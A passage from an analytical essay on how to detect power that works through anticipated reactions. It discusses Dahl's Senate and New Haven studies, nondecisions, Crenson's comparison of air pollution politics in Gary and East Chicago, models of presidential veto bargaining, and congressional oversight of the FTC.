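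The effect does not show how secure A's power is. If A would strike 51% of the time, the effect is also 100 points, but B would start picking X if B's estimate of that chance fell by just over one point. If A would strike 90% of the time, the estimate could fall by almost 40 points before B's choice changed.

A large preference-flip effect doesn't show that B is afraid of A, either. The soldier who obeys sentries on principle would walk on if the sentry wanted him to, and the figurehead godfather's men would follow him if he changed his mind, but none of them comply out of fear. A test of Friedrich's rule therefore also needs evidence of what happens when A loses the capacity to react.

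The next table shows what B would do under each test, depending on B's real reason for picking Y. In the second and third columns, B knows about the change in A.

| Why B picks Y | A loses the capacity to strike | A's wishes reverse | B's estimate of a strike falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B fears a strike that A would carry out | Switches to X | Switches to X | Switches to X, and A usually strikes |
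| B fears a strike that A would never carry out | Switches to X | Switches to X | Switches to X, and no strike follows |
| B wrongly thinks that A wants Y | Switches to X | Stays with Y | Switches to X, and no strike follows |
| B accepts A's authority or is devoted to A | Stays with Y | Switches to X | Stays with Y |
| B prefers Y, or has another reason unrelated to A | Stays with Y | Stays with Y | Stays with Y |

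B may be wrong about A's wishes and pick Y to please A when A actually wants X. If A came to want Y and B heard about it, B would still pick Y. The effect is therefore zero, which is correct because A was getting nothing from B's mistake.

Suppose a researcher tells one group that A wants X and another that A wants Y. The first group picks X and the second picks Y, so the effect is 100 points. This experiment measures the power A would have if B were well informed. To measure the power A has now, the researcher has to leave one group with its existing beliefs.

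### Evidence that each test needs

Lukes and Haglund think that every conception of power reflects some moral and political viewpoint, including those that scholars present as purely analytic. The choice of counterfactual supports their view to some extent. Someone who tests only what happens when A loses its sanctions has decided that devotion to A doesn't count as A's power, and people who worry about charismatic leaders may reasonably disagree. Once the investigator has stated the claim, though, there is much less choice about which counterfactual to test.

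For a claim about a particular veto or order, the right counterfactual is one in which something stopped A from issuing it. The evidence, which is comparatively easy to find, consists of a record of what A did and similar cases in which a court, a deadline or an accident stopped A from doing it.

The counterfactual in which A loses the capacity to sanction B comes closest to Friedrich's claim, because it removes the reaction B is supposed to fear without changing what A wants. The investigator needs a case in which A lost a sanction for reasons unrelated to B's plans, and evidence of when B found out. B must also believe that the loss will last. An official who expects the minister to regain the power by next year may see no point in starting a two-year project that the minister dislikes. A may also have other sanctions, in which case B's failure to change course shows only that the lost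 one was not essential.

Reversing A's wishes suits the broader question of whether A gets what it wants. It is also practical because offices often change hands while their powers stay the same, and the new holder may want the opposite of what the last one wanted. But an election that brings in a new president may also change what Congress wants, and the new president may be more or less willing to use the veto. The investigator therefore needs separate evidence of B's own preferences before and after the change, such as early drafts or private rankings of the options.

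A change in B's belief is the hardest to document and the most informative, since it shows both whether B was holding back and whether A would have struck. It requires a record of what B expected, ideally as a probability, and something that altered that expectation without altering A, such as a false rumor or a bad forecast like the one the British government apparently made over Venezuela. If B tries X and A strikes, B's earlier caution was justified. If A does nothing, one case proves little, because an A who strikes nine times in ten will let one attempt in ten pass. Such an A would let three attempts in a row pass only one time in a thousand, so three unpunished attempts would be strong evidence that B's fear was unfounded, provided that A noticed them and treated each one separately.

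## Searching decision records and comparing towns

Votes, vetoes and reversals are usually the easiest evidence to find, so researchers who wanted to measure power often began with them. Dahl and two colleagues used roll-call votes, which record how each member voted, to rank 34 US senators by their influence over the Senate's decisions. They made one ranking for foreign policy and another for tax and economic policy. All 34 senators had held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954.

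The researchers wanted to know how much difference each senator's efforts made before a vote. Nobody had kept a systematic record of those efforts, so they used each senator's vote as a sign of what he had worked for. They then compared senators in pairs. In the usual case, Walter George ranked above William Knowland if the Senate was more likely to pass a bill that George supported and Knowland opposed than one that Knowland supported and George opposed.

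The researchers tabulated 158 of the 561 possible pairs for foreign policy and 206 for tax. Dahl thought the results roughly matched what people already knew about the Senate. George ranked near the top of both lists. Pat McCarran ranked last on foreign policy but in the top group on tax, so a single ranking of senators by power would have been misleading.

### The chameleon

Dahl's name for the senator who earns a perfect score by guessing how the majority will vote was the chameleon. In this case, he pointed out, the Senate has power over the senator. A "satellite" is a chameleon who copies one powerful colleague. If Clyde Hoey had always followed George, he would have ranked as high as George without influencing anybody. (Hoey did rank high on both lists, though Dahl said he had no evidence that Hoey behaved this way.)

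Guessing can badly distort a score. Suppose a senator works for 10 bills and against 10 others, and the Senate passes 6 of the first group and 5 of the second. His apparent influence is the difference between the two pass rates, 10 percentage points. On 80 more bills he does no work but guesses the result correctly, voting for the 48 that pass and against the 32 that fail. Over all 100 votes, the Senate passes 54 of the 58 bills he votes for (93%) and 5 of the 42 he votes against (12%), which raises his apparent influence to 81 points.

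Dahl's remedy was to count a guess as "doing nothing". Such cases cancel out of his measure, so the 80 guesses no longer affect the score, which returns to 10. But applying this remedy requires knowing what each senator did before the vote, which was the missing information in the first place. Dahl admitted that such observations were rare for past sessions, and asked which institutions were likely to have them if the Senate did not.

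The remedy also discards evidence useful for studying advance compliance. The chameleon is a B who adjusts to the majority, and he did so in each of his 80 guesses. Leaving them out corrects his score but doesn't credit the majority with any influence over him.

Roll calls also omit bills that nobody introduced, a gap that better data on senators' efforts would not fill. Suppose colleagues are so afraid of a committee chairman that they never introduce a tax bill he would oppose. He then votes for every tax bill that reaches the floor, and a researcher can't work out how bills fare when he opposes them. A chairman whom colleagues often defied would cast votes both for and against tax bills, and might rank high in power.

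### The New Haven committee

Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, had a similar problem. It measured influence roughly, by counting how often a person successfully initiated an important policy or vetoed one that someone else had initiated. By that measure, the Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent residents involved in the city's redevelopment, had almost no power. It initiated no proposals and never vetoed one from the mayor, Richard Lee.

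*Two Faces of Power* replied that the commission might just as well have been "so powerful that Lee ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with". Dahl himself had written that Lee was particularly skillful at estimating what the commission would support or reject, so there was some evidence that Lee anticipated its reactions. But Dahl had not tried to find out how far those estimates limited what Lee proposed.

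The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger (1971) defended Dahl in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*. He had watched Lee and his chief lieutenants at work, and pointed out that the lack of vetoes was only one piece of Dahl's evidence. According to Wolfinger, Lee had won the commission over and made use of it, and by the early 1960s it had a somewhat tarnished reputation as the mayor's creature. Wolfinger also compared New Haven with other cities on a measure based on federal grants for urban renewal. New Haven's figure in 1966 was $790.25 per resident, against an average of $53.51 for all cities.

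These figures make it hard to believe that Lee was timid about redevelopment as a whole. But they don't show which projects he left out, and a program almost fifteen times the average size is also what we would expect if businessmen wanted redevelopment as much as he did. On balance, Wolfinger's evidence suggests that the commission was weak, since residents would hardly have dismissed it as the mayor's tool if he had been afraid of it. It doesn't show that the businessmen the commission represented were weak too. *Two Faces of Power* quotes Dahl's observation that New Haven's mayors appointed businessmen to the city's Board of Finance to create confidence in their financial policies. Those appointments look like an adjustment to an expected reaction. The article criticizes Dahl for discussing tax rates only in general terms, without examining the board's decisions.

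Dahl took some account of anticipation, arguing that voters had indirect influence over New Haven's leaders because elected officials thought ahead to the next election. Lukes (1974), in *Power*, used this argument against him, saying that the same kind of influence could stop officials from raising proposals they knew an elite would not accept. Dahl had credited voters with influence they never visibly used, yet he took the commission's lack of vetoes as evidence against its influence.

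Wolfinger partly answered this too. He had directly observed Lee's constant worry about the next election rather than assuming it. This is the right sort of evidence because it concerns what B had in mind when choosing. It would have settled more if he had also reported which plans Lee gave up because of voters and which because of businessmen.

Such evidence can also correct an investigator's guess about who fears whom. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle in which the sociologist Delbert Miller identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of them favored a proposed right-to-work law, the most important issue decided in the city during the research, but were afraid to say so in public, and the measure failed. In Springdale, the small town where the school administrators kept quiet, the village board gave in to well-supported demands because it feared a rival slate of candidates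 would take its seats.

The political scientist David Baldwin explains in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl changed his definition of influence in response to Nagel's work. From 1976, Dahl defined it in terms of A's preferences leading to a change in B's behavior, and said the main advantage was that this made the rule of anticipated reactions easier to take into account. Baldwin also thinks the critics of *Who Governs?* were unfair because they attacked only one of its six practical measures of influence. That point is fair, but the measure they attacked was the one that could not distinguish a weak commission from one that others feared.

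### Two records with five reversals each

Friedrich infers wide influence from a few reversals. We can test this inference by imagining two worlds, in both of which B makes 100 decisions and A reverses 5 of them.

In the first world, B prefers X in all 100 decisions, but A would strike down any X. B anticipates this 95 times and picks Y. The other 5 times, B wrongly expects A to let X pass and picks X, and A strikes it down. All 100 decisions end in Y. In the second world, B picks X every time. A seldom cares and strikes it down only 5 times, so 5 decisions end in Y and 95 in X.

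Friedrich's inference is right in the first world and wrong in the second. The number of reversals is 5 in both, so we can't use it to tell which one we are in. An investigator who thought the two equally likely before counting should still think so afterwards.

The next table adds a world that is harder to detect. In it, B wants Y for its own sake 95 times and X 5 times. B chooses without considering A, who strikes down every X.

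| | B fears A | A seldom cares | B usually agrees with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times B picks X | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Times A strikes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Decisions that end in Y | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Share of X choices that A strikes | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Preference-flip effect on the outcome | 100 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Effect left after subtracting the strike rate | 95 points | 0 | 0 |

The most useful figure to add is the number of times B did something A disliked. Dividing the 5 strikes by that number gives 100% in the first world and 5% in the second. To count these cases, the investigator has to use A's speeches, private letters or financial interests to work out what A wanted in the cases that A let pass. Crowe's single remembered reversal at the Foreign Office would be much more informative if we knew how often officials had gone against public opinion.

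The strikes may also differ. If B fears A, each strike happens because B misjudged A, so it should surprise B and should come when circumstances are unfamiliar or A has sent mixed signals. If A seldom cares, the strikes should cluster on the subjects A does care about, and they need not surprise B.

A change of personnel offers another test. Suppose B's replacement knows nothing about A and picks X half the time. The next 100 decisions would bring 50 strikes in the first world but only two or three in the second.

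None of these tests separates the first world from the third. In both, A strikes every X, and a newcomer who picks X half the time would suffer 50 strikes. Only evidence of what B wanted can distinguish them. Investigators could draw 20 of the 95 untouched decisions at random and look for earlier drafts. Friedrich's inference would be well supported if most of the 20 had an abandoned draft of X with notes about A's likely objection, but not if the records showed that B had planned Y from the start.

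### Grievances that never become issues

Looking for abandoned drafts works only if B wrote one. Bachrach and Baratz were interested in demands that people might never make. They defined nondecision-making as the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures.

When the later book *Power and Poverty* (1970) applied the idea to Baltimore, a nondecision became a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger objected that this seemed to cover every occasion on which the decision-maker wins. The book's examples included conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and a business association's support for racial integration, which it counted on the ground that this support helped keep militant and middle-class black residents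 divided. If conservative and liberal appointments both count as nondecisions, it is hard to think of an appointment that the definition would exclude.

Lukes had nearly the opposite complaint. He thought the Baltimore study was superficial because it dealt only with individual decisions by the mayor and business leaders and neglected the inactivity and institutions that had kept black residents from even trying to enter the city's politics.

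The political scientist Nelson Polsby raised a more basic objection, which Lukes quotes at length. For every event there are endless alternatives that did not happen, so a researcher has to decide which matter. Polsby would accept outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get, but not alternatives that outsiders chose without regard to what residents wanted or did. He thought that if residents had openly pursued their goals, the methods used in New Haven would probably detect those goals.

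Polsby is right to demand evidence of what people wanted, and an investigator should first ask the same question about B. But residents who have given up in advance do not openly pursue anything, so the New Haven methods would miss them.

Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated the claim that nobody can observe a nondecision. They conceded that it is invisible, but thought researchers could observe the underlying grievance and the values and procedures that keep it from becoming an issue. *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* later accused Debnam of contradicting himself by arguing that the ordinary analysis of decisions could detect nondecisions while also calling them non-events that nobody can observe. Even if the accusation is fair, researchers still need a way to detect nondecisions. A survey can reveal grievances, and Bachrach and Baratz surveyed a sample of Baltimore's residents, but according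 to Wolfinger their book hardly mentions the findings.

Wolfinger's objection goes further than Polsby's. Suppose a theory predicts that people in a certain position would complain if left to themselves, but they don't. Either somebody's power stopped them or the theory is wrong, and their silence doesn't show which. Lukes replied that difficulty in showing that power was present does not prove it was absent. He is right, but that still leaves both explanations open. A better reply is to check whether similar people elsewhere, who were not under the same power, complained.

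### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson made such a comparison in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He wanted to know why many American cities had failed to make dirty air a political issue. As Lukes recounts, Crenson first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population fully explained the differences between cities. He then studied East Chicago and Gary, neighboring Indiana cities that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

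U.S. Steel had built Gary and was responsible for its prosperity. East Chicago had several steel companies, so no single firm had the same hold on the town. Crenson concluded that U.S. Steel's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" had been enough to keep air pollution from coming up as an issue in Gary. When campaigners did raise it, the company's executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing. One campaigner thought they might have got somewhere if there had been a fight. The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to act. Crenson held that U.S. Steel then influenced the content of the pollution ordinance, still without taking any action.

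Testing Friedrich's rule would require seeing what B does when A loses the capacity to hurt B and B knows it. Crenson's comparison of two cities is a fairly close substitute. Steelmakers in both cities presumably disliked paying to control smoke, but no single company could do East Chicago as much harm as U.S. Steel could do Gary.

Polsby's method would have detected part of what happened in Gary. For some years campaigners there openly tried and failed to get an ordinance, and a search of the record could find those attempts. The comparison with East Chicago is indispensable for the earlier years, when nobody raised the issue. Without it, we might suppose that people in steel towns before 1950 did not think of smoke as a problem for city government.

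One objection to comparing Gary with East Chicago is that Gary had a strong party organization, while East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance. Party leaders who deal in jobs and favors have little use for clean air, which benefits everyone slightly instead of rewarding particular people. Because the cities differed in both industry and party organization, comparing them can't show which difference delayed Gary's ordinance.

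Crenson used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities to test the ideas he had drawn from comparing two. Pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power or stayed silent about dirty air. A strong party also tended to hold the issue back. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to advance, because party leaders could use it to bargain for industry's support. If that pattern held in Gary, the city's party organization should have helped the campaigners, and U.S. Steel accounts for more of the delay than the original comparison suggests.

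It is also possible that U.S. Steel and some other obstacle were each enough to stop the issue. Lukes describes the general problem. If two parties act on B at once, and either would have been enough to change what B does, then removing one makes no difference, although both had the power to produce the result. A comparison would therefore not reveal a company's power if every city without such a company had something else sufficient to silence the campaigners. Even 51 cities may be too few to cover all the combinations of obstacles.

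Crenson also described a reason for inaction that doesn't involve fear. Industry bears the cost of controlling smoke and resists strongly, while the benefits are spread so thinly that few people push for them. Wolfinger's article cites the economist Mancur Olson's related argument that staying out of a collective campaign can be rational because one person's effort will hardly affect the result. But these reasons applied in East Chicago too, so they can't by themselves explain why Gary took thirteen years longer.

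### Clean air and jobs

Lukes used Gary as his best example of power that works largely through inaction. He argued that the case provides the required counterfactual and mechanism. There is good reason to think that people would rather not be poisoned, and Crenson had shown how U.S. Steel kept that preference from having any effect. Lukes admitted that a fuller explanation would have to include other institutions and ideas.

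Lukes also assumed, in parentheses, that controlling pollution did not necessarily mean unemployment. Baldwin objects that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". A steelworker might want clean air and still think it isn't worth risking his job. In the 2005 second edition of his book, Lukes accepted that he had been wrong to treat people as having a single set of interests, when they have many that often conflict.

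Whether the fear of losing jobs is evidence of U.S. Steel's power depends on what residents expected. If they thought the company would cut production to punish the city, or move work elsewhere to avoid the rules, they were anticipating its reaction, and would have stopped holding back if its managers had supported an ordinance. But the city would have been just as silent if residents thought the cost of clean air would destroy jobs whatever the managers wanted. In that case the managers' wishes would have made no difference, and the preference-flip effect would be zero.

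Differences in what residents want can look like strong evidence that dominant companies suppress an issue. Suppose, using invented figures, that the pollution issue comes up in 6 of 20 company towns (30%) and 12 of 20 other towns (60%). Suppose also that a survey finds that most residents want pollution control, even if some jobs are lost, in only 8 of the company towns but 16 of the others, and that the issue came up only in those places. Among the towns where most residents want pollution control, the issue then came up in 75% of both groups (6 of 8 and 12 of 16), so the whole difference between the original rates came from what residents wanted.

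Lukes would object to this adjustment for preferences, because a dominant company may have shaped what residents want. Crenson likewise thought that local institutions and leaders could have considerable control over what people choose to care about. If they are right, the adjustment hides some of the company's power. But Friedrich described a different kind of power, in which people hold back because they expect a reaction. Residents who don't want an ordinance are not holding back, so a study of anticipated reactions should make the adjustment and report the shaping of preferences as a separate claim.

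The comparison can't show whether U.S. Steel would have retaliated, either. Interviews about a company's reputation show what local leaders believed, which matters for explaining why they kept quiet. They may still have been wrong about U.S. Steel, since its executives never took a clear position against controlling smoke.

Threats may also have been made privately and left no trace in the public record. *The Politics of Pollution in “The Region”* (2018), by the Indiana Historical Bureau, quotes Carl Weigand, the acting chief of air pollution control who was dealing with a smelter in the same industrial area in 1969. He said that sometimes a company only had to call a councilman or city hall and mention that "we could move this operation", and the pollution rules would go unenforced. Officials who give in to such a call are responding to an ordinary threat, not complying in advance. Weigand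 was not describing U.S. Steel or the years before Gary's ordinance, but similar calls could have been made there without appearing in the public record. To rule them out, a researcher would have to ask the people who would have received them.

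## Inferring power from models of bargaining and vetoes

Crenson needed a second city because Gary's record couldn't show what would have happened without U.S. Steel. Some institutions offer no such comparison. As the political scientist Charles Cameron points out in *The Presidential Veto*, every American president has had the veto, so nobody can observe the laws Congress would pass if presidents lacked that power. An investigator can still work out the missing case by modeling what each party wants, who moves first and what each can do to stop the other.

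Suppose we can represent a policy, such as spending on a program, as a point on a line. The policy is now at 0. Congress wants 10, the President wants 4, and each prefers whatever is closer to its own ideal. Congress passes a bill, which the President signs or vetoes, and a veto leaves the policy at 0. Since 0 is 4 away from what the President wants, he will sign anything up to 8, which is also 4 away. (At exactly 8 he is indifferent, and we assume he signs.) Congress therefore passes 8. The record contains one signed bill and no vetoes, but Congress would have passed 10 if the President had no veto power.

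Here the President is A and Congress is B. Cameron and McCarty (2004) set out the general version in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*. If the President wants more than the existing policy but less than Congress does, Congress passes the lower of two policies: its own ideal, or twice the President's ideal minus the existing policy. When both sides know each other's preferences, vetoes never happen, however much the veto changes the law, so the frequency of vetoes does not measure the extent of veto power.

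The model also predicts when a veto is useless. A president who wanted 20 would rather have 10 than 0, so Congress could ignore his threats and pass 10. The veto should therefore help presidents who want to spend less than Congress and do little for those who want to spend more. Cameron and McCarty report that a 1988 study by Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins found this pattern in federal spending. The pattern is better evidence of anticipation than a count of vetoes, because a president who relied on popularity or persuasion should have been able to move spending in either direction.

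So far the example has ignored overrides. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so the decisive legislator is the one whose vote completes the two-thirds majority. If that legislator wants 4.5, he or she will support anything up to 9, and Congress can pass 9 even if the President vetoes it. An investigator who ignored overrides would then use the President's preferences to explain a law that depended on that legislator's preferences.

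### How far the law moves when a player's wishes change

Napel and Widgrén (2003), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, measure a player's power by how much the outcome would change if that player's preferences or behavior changed. In the preference-based version, the investigator moves one player's ideal slightly, keeps the other players' ideals fixed, and works out the new equilibrium. If the President's ideal moves from 4 to 3, the law moves from 8 to 6, so he scores 2. If Congress's ideal moves from 10 to 9 or 11, the law stays at 8, so Congress scores 0. As with the preference-flip effect, Congress has to learn of the President's change before it chooses a bill.

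It is hard to believe that Congress has no power here. It wrote the bill and got within 2 of what it wanted, while the President ended up 4 away, no better off than under the old policy. If the President made the offer and Congress could only accept or reject it, the law would be 4, so the right to make the offer moves the law 4 closer to what Congress wants. The measure misses this effect because it varies only the players' preferences, not the rules. It also misses the effect of larger changes in preferences. For example, if Congress wanted 5, the law would be 5.

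Napel and Widgrén allow for larger changes and for changes in what a player does. The President was ready to sign anything up to 8, so Congress could have produced any law from 0 to 8. If the bill was fixed at 8, the President could have kept the policy at 0. Each could have moved the law by as much as 8, so this version ranks them equally.

To measure power across many decisions, Napel and Widgrén average a player's score over the preferences the players might have. In their example, one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to five voters and needs four votes. If each player's ideal outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the proposer's average score is 0.625 and each voter's is 0.15. The five voters' averages add up to 0.75, slightly more than the proposer's.

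We can do the same for the veto example by letting both ideals fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The President constrains Congress only if his ideal is less than half of Congress's, which happens a quarter of the time. He scores 2 in those cases and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.5. Congress scores 1 in the remaining three quarters, for an average of 0.75. Congress therefore ranks first on average, although the President ranks first on the original bill. To explain a particular law, an investigator should use the score for that law, since the average includes many cases in which the President would have signed whatever Congress wanted.

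Napel and Widgrén reject an earlier, simpler index of power because it measures success, meaning how close the outcome comes to each player's ideal. In their example, the leader of a group of boys proposes what to do each afternoon, and the others vote on it. The leader's little brother joins in without a vote but tends to like the same things as the leader. The index gives the little brother more power than the boys who vote.

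### Why vetoes happen at all

Suppose Congress knows that the President wants either 4 or 3, but not which. He would sign 6 in either case, but would sign 8 only if he wants 4. If Congress passes 8 and he wants 3, he vetoes it and the policy stays at 0. Passing 8 is worth the risk for Congress when the chance that he wants 3 is below 25%.

| Chance that the President wants 3 | Bill Congress passes | Bills vetoed | Average policy | Average change due to the veto |
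|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 0% | 8 | 2 |
| 10% | 8 | 10% | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 8 | 20% | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 6 | 0% | 6 | 4 |
| 100% | 6 | 0% | 6 | 4 |

The last column compares the average policy with 10, the policy Congress would enact if there were no veto. As with the strikes in the X/Y example, vetoes stop just when the power to veto changes policy most.

Observed vetoes are therefore an unrepresentative sample. When 20% of presidents want 3 and 80% want 4, every veto comes from a president who wants 3, so a researcher who studied only vetoed bills would think that all presidents want 3. If Congress responded to a veto by passing 6, the researcher would also see a concession of 2 but miss the one Congress had already made by passing 8 instead of 10.

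A veto doesn't prove that the President preferred the existing policy to the bill. In an example from Cameron and McCarty, with their numbers multiplied by ten, the President wants 6, while Congress wants 10 and suspects he may want only 2.5. He would rather accept a bill at 10 than keep the existing policy at 0. But if a veto convinces Congress that he wants 2.5, its next offer will be 5, which is only 1 away from his ideal. He does better by vetoing the first bill as long as the chance that the veto kills the legislation for good is below 60%.

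### Vetoes and concessions since 1945

Cameron counted 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, about 2% of the bills Congress passed. Among very important bills passed when the President's party did not control Congress, the rate was as high as 20%. He separated bills by importance because presidents had mostly vetoed trivial ones, and a simple count gives those vetoes the same weight as vetoes of major bills. In one week of June 1947, for example, Harry Truman vetoed both the Taft-Hartley Act, a major labor law, and a bill to help the guardian of a child named Hunter Hoagland.

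Even a count of important vetoes can mislead. Ranking presidents by vetoes would make Gerald Ford look much more powerful than George W. Bush. Ford used the veto heavily because he faced huge opposition majorities and had few other ways to influence legislation. Bush vetoed very little in his first years, and Cameron attributes this partly to the deference Democrats showed him after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

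Cameron's book *Veto Bargaining* (2000) examines what vetoes achieve. Truman vetoed Republican tax cuts three times in the Congress of 1947–48. Congress had reduced the cut for the wealthiest Americans by 15% by the time it had a version that could win an override. According to adambrown.info's *Cameron*, a set of student notes on the book, Congress made some concession in 80% of the bills it passed again after a veto. The notes are a weak source for the exact figure, but Cameron also describes such concessions as common and apparently substantial in a later review.

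Veto threats provide evidence about bills that the President signed. In *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000) examined 443 bills that Congress sent to presidents between 1945 and 1992. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of them. Congress gave way completely on 10 of these, and presidents signed them all. It gave way partly on 63, of which presidents signed 27, and not at all on 33, all of which they vetoed.

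A sample that overrepresents vetoes can also make concessions look much rarer than they are. Cameron and colleagues included every vetoed bill of any importance but only a sample of the signed ones. In their raw data, the President signed after a partial concession in 25% of the cases with a threat. Adjusting for the sampling raised the estimate to 53%.

The study leaves out bills that Congress abandoned after a veto threat. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, which covers the decades up to 2016, reports that more than three quarters of 844 threatened bills never passed. However, 58% of unthreatened bills that got through one chamber also failed, so many of the threatened bills would probably have failed anyway.

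Concessions that follow a threat show that Congress adjusts to vetoes it expects. They make it more plausible that Congress also adjusts without being threatened, but they don't measure this advance compliance. Cameron and McCarty describe a test that comes closer to doing so. Presidents gain most from a reputation for toughness early in their terms, when they still have many bills to bargain over, so an opposing Congress should accommodate them more at the start. McCarty found that presidents' rates of support in Congress fell over time under divided government, but not when one party controlled both branches. If presidents were simply losing popularity, we would expect a decline in both cases.

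Uncertainty may not explain most vetoes, though. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, Gilmour read news reports from when Congress passed each bill that was later vetoed, covering six Congresses between 1987 and 2000. Of 78 important vetoes, observers had called 30 certain and reported threats of another 17. Only 13 had been in doubt. To test the reports' reliability, Gilmour also examined 86 contested bills that became law. Reporters had not called a veto certain for any of them, and only one was under a veto threat when it passed.

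Gilmour concluded that Congress often passes a popular bill, such as one on family leave, so that voters will blame the President for vetoing it. If so, the bill is a poor guide to what Congress would do if there were no veto. A Congress that wants 7 might pass 10 for show, knowing the bill won't become law. An investigator who assumed Congress would pass 10 without a veto would then overestimate the President's power.

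Gilmour's evidence is persuasive about the final vote, but Congress may have been less certain what the president would do months earlier, when it was drafting the bill. The evidence is also more consistent with the findings on veto threats than it first appears. After Congress made concessions, presidents signed many bills they had threatened to veto, so the threats remaining at the final vote were mostly ones they meant to carry out.

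### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Congress may also be the party whose reaction others anticipate. In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, became much more active on behalf of consumers, and for several years Congress did little to restrain it. In 1979 and 1980, Congress held hostile hearings and passed a law limiting the agency's powers. Many interpreted this as Congress finally reining in a runaway agency.

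Barry Weingast and Mark Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, interpreted the quiet years as a sign of control. An agency that expects Congress to reward good behavior and punish bad needs little supervision, so effective control should produce few hearings and sanctions. Their evidence was that the FTC's mix of cases varied with how liberal the members of its Senate oversight subcommittee were, as measured by ratings of their votes. They argued that the later attack came because senators who had favored an active FTC left the subcommittee and their successors did not share that view.

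In *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"*, Terry Moe (1987) replied to Weingast and Moran that a lack of visible oversight is also what we would see if Congress left the agency alone. He objected that they had a theory of what legislators wanted but hardly any theory of the agency, which had its own goals and knew things that Congress did not. He also used the FTC's history to argue that other forces had shaped its behavior, including presidential appointments and the agency's own leaders and staff.

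Weingast and Moran were right to ask whether the agency's behavior changed when its overseers' wishes did. But the senators and the agency could both have been responding to the same national enthusiasm for consumer protection, and the correlation can't rule this out. The crackdown is also inconclusive. It shows that Congress could punish the FTC, as Friedrich's condition of a visible reversal requires. But an agency that followed its overseers closely should have changed course when the subcommittee did, leaving Congress little to punish. The FTC must have misjudged the new members, been slow to adjust, or not been following the subcommittee in the first place.

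A better test would use a change in the subcommittee unrelated to public opinion, such as the death of a senator, while the FTC kept the same leaders and senior staff. The researcher would look at the cases the agency opened after it heard about the change but before any hearing or threat to its budget. The agency's choice of cases should move toward what the new members want if fear of Congress had been controlling it, and stay the same if Congress had been leaving it alone or the agency had agreed with the old members.

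Congress may also be quiet because it can't win. Suppose the President tells an agency to move policy from 0 to 4, his own ideal. He will then veto any further change, so a Congress that wants 10 is stuck at 4, although it could have had 8 by acting first. In 2008 Congress passed a bill banning waterboarding, a practice widely viewed as torture that the CIA had used on terrorism suspects. President Bush vetoed it, and the override failed. If Congress had foreseen this and never passed the bill, an observer might have taken its silence for approval.

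### What the model has to get right

The size of the veto's effect depends heavily on what Congress wanted, which you can't tell from the bill alone. Congress would have passed a bill at 8 whether its ideal was 10, 9 or 8, and the veto would have moved the law by 2, 1 or 0 respectively. Members' statements from before they knew who would be president are better evidence of that ideal than their votes, because they mostly voted on bills that had already been adjusted.

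Comparing friendly and hostile presidents doesn't fully solve this, because presidents also help to write legislation. Suppose Congress would pass 10 bills by itself, 11 with a friendly president's help and 8 under a hostile president's veto threat. Congress would pass 3 fewer bills under the hostile president than under the friendly one, but the veto threat would account for only 2 of them.

The model also assumes that the parties care only about the policy, know the rules, and respond sensibly to what they expect. Researchers can test these assumptions by listing the outcomes the model rules out and checking whether they occur. Cameron and colleagues did this for two models of veto threats. In the first, a president would lose so much by breaking a public pledge that he always keeps it. In the second, a president loses nothing by making a threat, but Congress learns something from it about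 what he will accept. Both models rule out the 33 cases in which a threat brought no concession. The first rules out another 56 outcomes that occurred, including the 27 bills that presidents signed after only a partial concession, so it clearly does worse.

The second model had an unfair advantage, however, because it also allows an equilibrium in which Congress ignores everything the President says. By switching between equilibria, a researcher could make the model fit almost any record, so on its own it can't be used to infer what would have happened without the veto. Cameron and colleagues had to add assumptions before they could test it.

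A model can also fail to explain a pattern that it should. In models like the one used here, vetoes should become more common as the President and Congress move further apart, but Cameron reports that measures of that distance explain the number of vetoes per Congress very poorly. The opposition's share of House seats explains it much better. Once that share passes half, each additional percentage point is associated with about one more veto per Congress, and Cameron doesn't know why. Estimates of the veto's effect that rely on those distances therefore deserve some suspicion, even when the prediction about a particular bill looks right.

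Researchers can also reject a good model by applying it to situations it doesn't cover. Cameron (2012), in *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions*, made this complaint about a study of override attempts. About half of the attempts should succeed if Congress wrote the bill to satisfy the legislator whose vote completes the two-thirds majority, but none should if it wrote the bill to satisfy the President. The study pooled these situations and found that the models failed. Cameron's objection is fair, but it could also excuse almost any failure if researchers decided afterward which situation each veto belonged to. They should sort the vetoes by the positions that legislators and the President held before the override vote, and do so before looking at which attempts succeeded.

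## Changing what people expect: experiments and sudden events

Bargaining models estimate what B would do without the fear of A's reaction. A more direct method is to change how B expects A to react and see if B's choice changes, whether or not A ever reacts. An experimenter can change the expectation deliberately, or an investigator can look for news that changed it.

### Taking away the right to refuse

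The simplest version uses two laboratory games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The dictator game is the same, except that the receiver has to take whatever the proposer gives. The receiver is A and the proposer is B.

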